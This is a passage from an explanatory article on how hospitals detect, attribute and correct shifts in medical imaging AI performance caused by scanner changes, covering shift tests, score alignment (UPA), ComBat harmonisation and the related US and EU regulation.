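Changes that affected only some of the pictures were also hard to detect. With 500 new pictures, the test found 82% of the changes that affected all of them, but only 44% of the changes that affected a tenth of them. A hospital with ten scanners should therefore test each one separately, because an update to one scanner would alter only about a tenth of the combined pictures.

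An alarm can go off even when the model is as accurate as before. In one experiment, the reference pictures showed objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the pictures most typical of the new data and checking the model's answers on those. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise recommends testing for a change in the data and then for a loss of performance.

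The model's own scores are a weak signal of scanner changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, varied the mix of six scanners in a collection of mammograms. With 250 new examinations, a test of the scores from a breast-density model detected 25% of the changes. Tests that compared image features detected at least 80%, unless the network that extracted the features was untrained.

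The best features came from networks trained without labels, which retain details that a classifier learns to ignore. Some changes that the score test missed may have been harmless for that classifier. But a new scanner could also raise some patients' scores and lower others', making individual answers wrong while leaving the overall distribution much the same. The score test worked better when the share of people with a disease changed, so the researchers combined both tests.

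The CheXstray monitoring system tests metadata, image features and model outputs together, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes another monitor, a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. If its AUC stays near 0.5, the classifier cannot distinguish them.

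All these tests require a compromise between speed and reliability. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that two monitoring packages generally detected more changes in satellite images when they had more images to compare. A clinic that examines 250 people a week needs four weeks to collect data from 1,000. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly on each of five machines, would also raise about 13 false alarms a year.

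### Has the machine changed, or the patients?

The 2024 study also includes a method for narrowing down the cause of an alarm. The software uses the model's scores to estimate what share of the new patients have the disease. It then draws a sample with the same share of diseased patients from the reference set and repeats the comparison. If the image features no longer differ, a change in prevalence explains the alarm. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and another comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

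With 500 new images, or 250 examinations for the mammograms, the procedure classified 89% of scanner changes correctly on average. It recognised 85% of prevalence changes from 500 images. When both the scanner and the prevalence had changed, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot tell an acquisition shift from a population shift. They suggest adding patient data such as age and sex. If these remain stable while the image features change abruptly on the day of an update, the machine is the likely cause.

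Noise and sharpness measured from the pixels, as Soliman did, reflect the machine more directly, but they also depend on the patient. Qurashi notes that fewer X-rays pass through larger patients, which makes their images noisier. A monitor could therefore mistake larger patients for a lower radiation dose.

MRI researchers are trying to build models that represent anatomy separately from appearance. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* cites a finding that demographic information was mainly in the anatomy features and only weakly present in the contrast features. If this holds for other data, a sudden change in the contrast features alone would suggest a new machine or setting.

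A related method divides a known loss of accuracy between the scanner and the people who labelled the images. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, use Shapley values, which average over the possible orders in which the causes could have changed. With two causes, the scanner's share is

½ [Δ_scanner + (Δ_both − Δ_labels)].

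Suppose a new scanner alone would lower the score by 2 points, new labelling alone by 3, and both together by 9. The scanner's share is ½ [2 + (9 − 3)] = 4 points, and the labelling's share is 5.

The researchers applied the method to brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres. When a model moved to a new centre, they attributed an average loss in Dice score of 6.5% to differences in image acquisition and 2.6% to differences in labelling. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.1% for acquisition. The method had no separate category for any differences between the centres' patients, so the acquisition share may include some of their effect.

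### Matching new scores to old ones

If a new machine has shifted a model's scores, a hospital can set a new threshold for it, as Kheiron did in Aberdeen, but this requires images with known diagnoses. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), which Roschewitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires only the scores. It has three steps:

1. Collect scores from the original equipment and from the new equipment, and calculate the cumulative distribution of each, F_ref and F_new.
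2. For a new score s, find F_new(s), the share of scores from the new equipment that are no higher.
3. Replace s with the score that has the same position in the reference set, s' = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), drawing straight lines between the known points.

For example, the two distributions might be:

| Share of people at or below the score | Original scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
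| 80% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a model flags scores above 0.30, which is 10% of people on the original scanner and 20% on the new one. UPA changes a score of 0.30 from the new scanner to 0.15, and a score of 0.50 to 0.30. It adjusts the scores in between proportionally, so 0.40 becomes 0.225. With the same threshold of 0.30, the model then flags 10% of people again.

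To test UPA, the researchers set a breast-cancer model's threshold on 3,221 examinations from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied the model to three makes that it had not seen in training. The Youden index changed as follows:

| Machine | Before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

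UPA largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three makes. The index barely moved for Siemens and GE, but it can stay the same when that balance changes. For example, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives an index of 0.60, and so does 80% for both. For IMS Giotto, the old threshold was so unsuitable that correcting it also raised the index.

UPA needed as few as 250 examinations from the new machine, which many screening centres could collect within days. It also keeps the scores meaningful as probabilities, which a new threshold does not. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.13 on the reference images and 0.29 on the new scanner, and alignment reduced the latter to 0.14.

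The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening old mammograms. UPA, which uses the previous two weeks of images each time, adapted quickly. However, the sharpening may not resemble a real update, and in the first weeks after a change, UPA still relies partly on images from before it.

Like a new threshold, UPA can't help if the new images make the model worse at ranking patients. It can even hide such a failure. If a faulty scanner made the model's scores random, UPA would still adjust those scores to the usual distribution, and the recall rate would look normal. A hospital that uses UPA therefore has to keep monitoring the original scores and the cancers found.

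### When more patients have the disease

UPA also assumes that disease is about equally common in both groups. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. The hospital calculated the reference distribution from 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, and then applies UPA at a clinic where 300 of 1,000 have it. The clinic uses the same scanner, so the scores need no correction.

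| | Reference group | Clinic, no correction | Clinic, after UPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 180 | 340 | 180 |
| Cases flagged | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 | 174 of 300 |
| Non-cases flagged | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 | 6 of 700 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 99% |

The model correctly flags more people at the clinic because more of them have the disease. UPA adjusts for this increase as if it were a fault, lowering the scores until the model flags 18% of people again. As a result, the model misses 96 more cases. The last column assumes that 217 people have very high scores, that 210 of them have the disease, and that the 180 people still flagged after the adjustment are a representative sample of the 217.

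In screening, the error would usually be smaller. If the share of screened women who have cancer rose from 1% to 2%, this model would flag 11.6% of all women screened instead of 10.8%, so UPA would make only a small mistaken correction. When the new prevalence is known, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend drawing a reference sample with the same prevalence. They advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

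### Harmonised measurements and varied training data

Statistical harmonisation corrects the data before they reach the model. ComBat, a widely used method that comes from genetics, estimates how far each scanner's measurements lie above or below those of the others and how widely they spread. In simplified form, it replaces a measurement x with

x' = m + (x − m − g) / d,

where m is the value expected for a person of that age and sex, g is the scanner's average deviation, and d is its relative spread.

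For example, if a scanner overstates the thickness of the brain's outer layer by 0.2 mm and its measurements have a normal spread, the formula corrects a measurement of 2.7 mm to 2.5 mm. But if that scanner's patients are younger, part of the 0.2 mm may be real. Adjusting for age can separate the effect of age from the scanner's error only if both scanners have examined people of similar ages. Harmonisation and UPA can therefore both misattribute a difference between patients to the machines.

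Harmonisation can correct several measurements by different amounts, so it may repair errors in the ranking of patients that UPA leaves in place. It works best on a limited set of measurements, such as volumes and thicknesses. For whole images, *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* describes software that keeps a scan's anatomy but makes it look as if it came from another scanner. In the tests the paper reports, the original scanner could no longer be identified from the new images, but the biological information remained. A clinic would still have to check that small lesions survive the conversion, since Qurashi warns that networks that calculate CT images can suppress subtle findings or create false ones.

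Training on many devices prepares a model in advance, without data from the new machine. It worked well for image decoders that the developers knew about. But Mia was trained on data from four manufacturers' machines and still needed new thresholds in Aberdeen. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that methods for training models to handle unfamiliar data mostly aim to preserve the AUC and do not guarantee that a threshold will remain suitable. They therefore recommend adding UPA to such training.

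### Rules for medical AI when the equipment changes

The main regulations apply to the AI product, while the scanner often comes from another company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Kumar and Blaivas explain that the guidance governs how companies may update adaptive algorithms without a new marketing submission. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a company with such a plan defines in advance what may change, how it will test the change and which monitoring results will trigger action.

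A company could use such a plan to prepare for recalibration on new scanners. But the plan covers changes to the AI product, so it does not by itself ensure that anyone tests the product after a hospital updates a scanner. Automatic corrections are also a problem because they alter an approved device without a person checking each change. Roschewitz and colleagues say companies would have to agree on these corrections with regulators and include human oversight. They suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can look for other causes.

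In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has its own procedures for product changes. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated medical devices. If a hospital changes its scanner in 2026, the duties therefore do not yet apply to its AI product.

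Professional recommendations address local equipment more directly. In May 2026, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved a document that, according to Soliman's summary, recommends testing tools locally before use, keeping an inventory of tools and versions, continuing to monitor them, and setting rules for when to stop using them. Hospitals that follow it can earn a voluntary designation, and formal accreditation may follow in 2027. Soliman argues that hospitals should also check the incoming images, because comparing AI results with radiologists' reports can reveal a decline in performance but not whether the scanner caused it.

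For tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of every change in scanner, staining or software and, where necessary, revalidating the model before switching it back on. Laboratories should also be able to return to the previous version, and should retrain a model only after investigating the cause of the problem.
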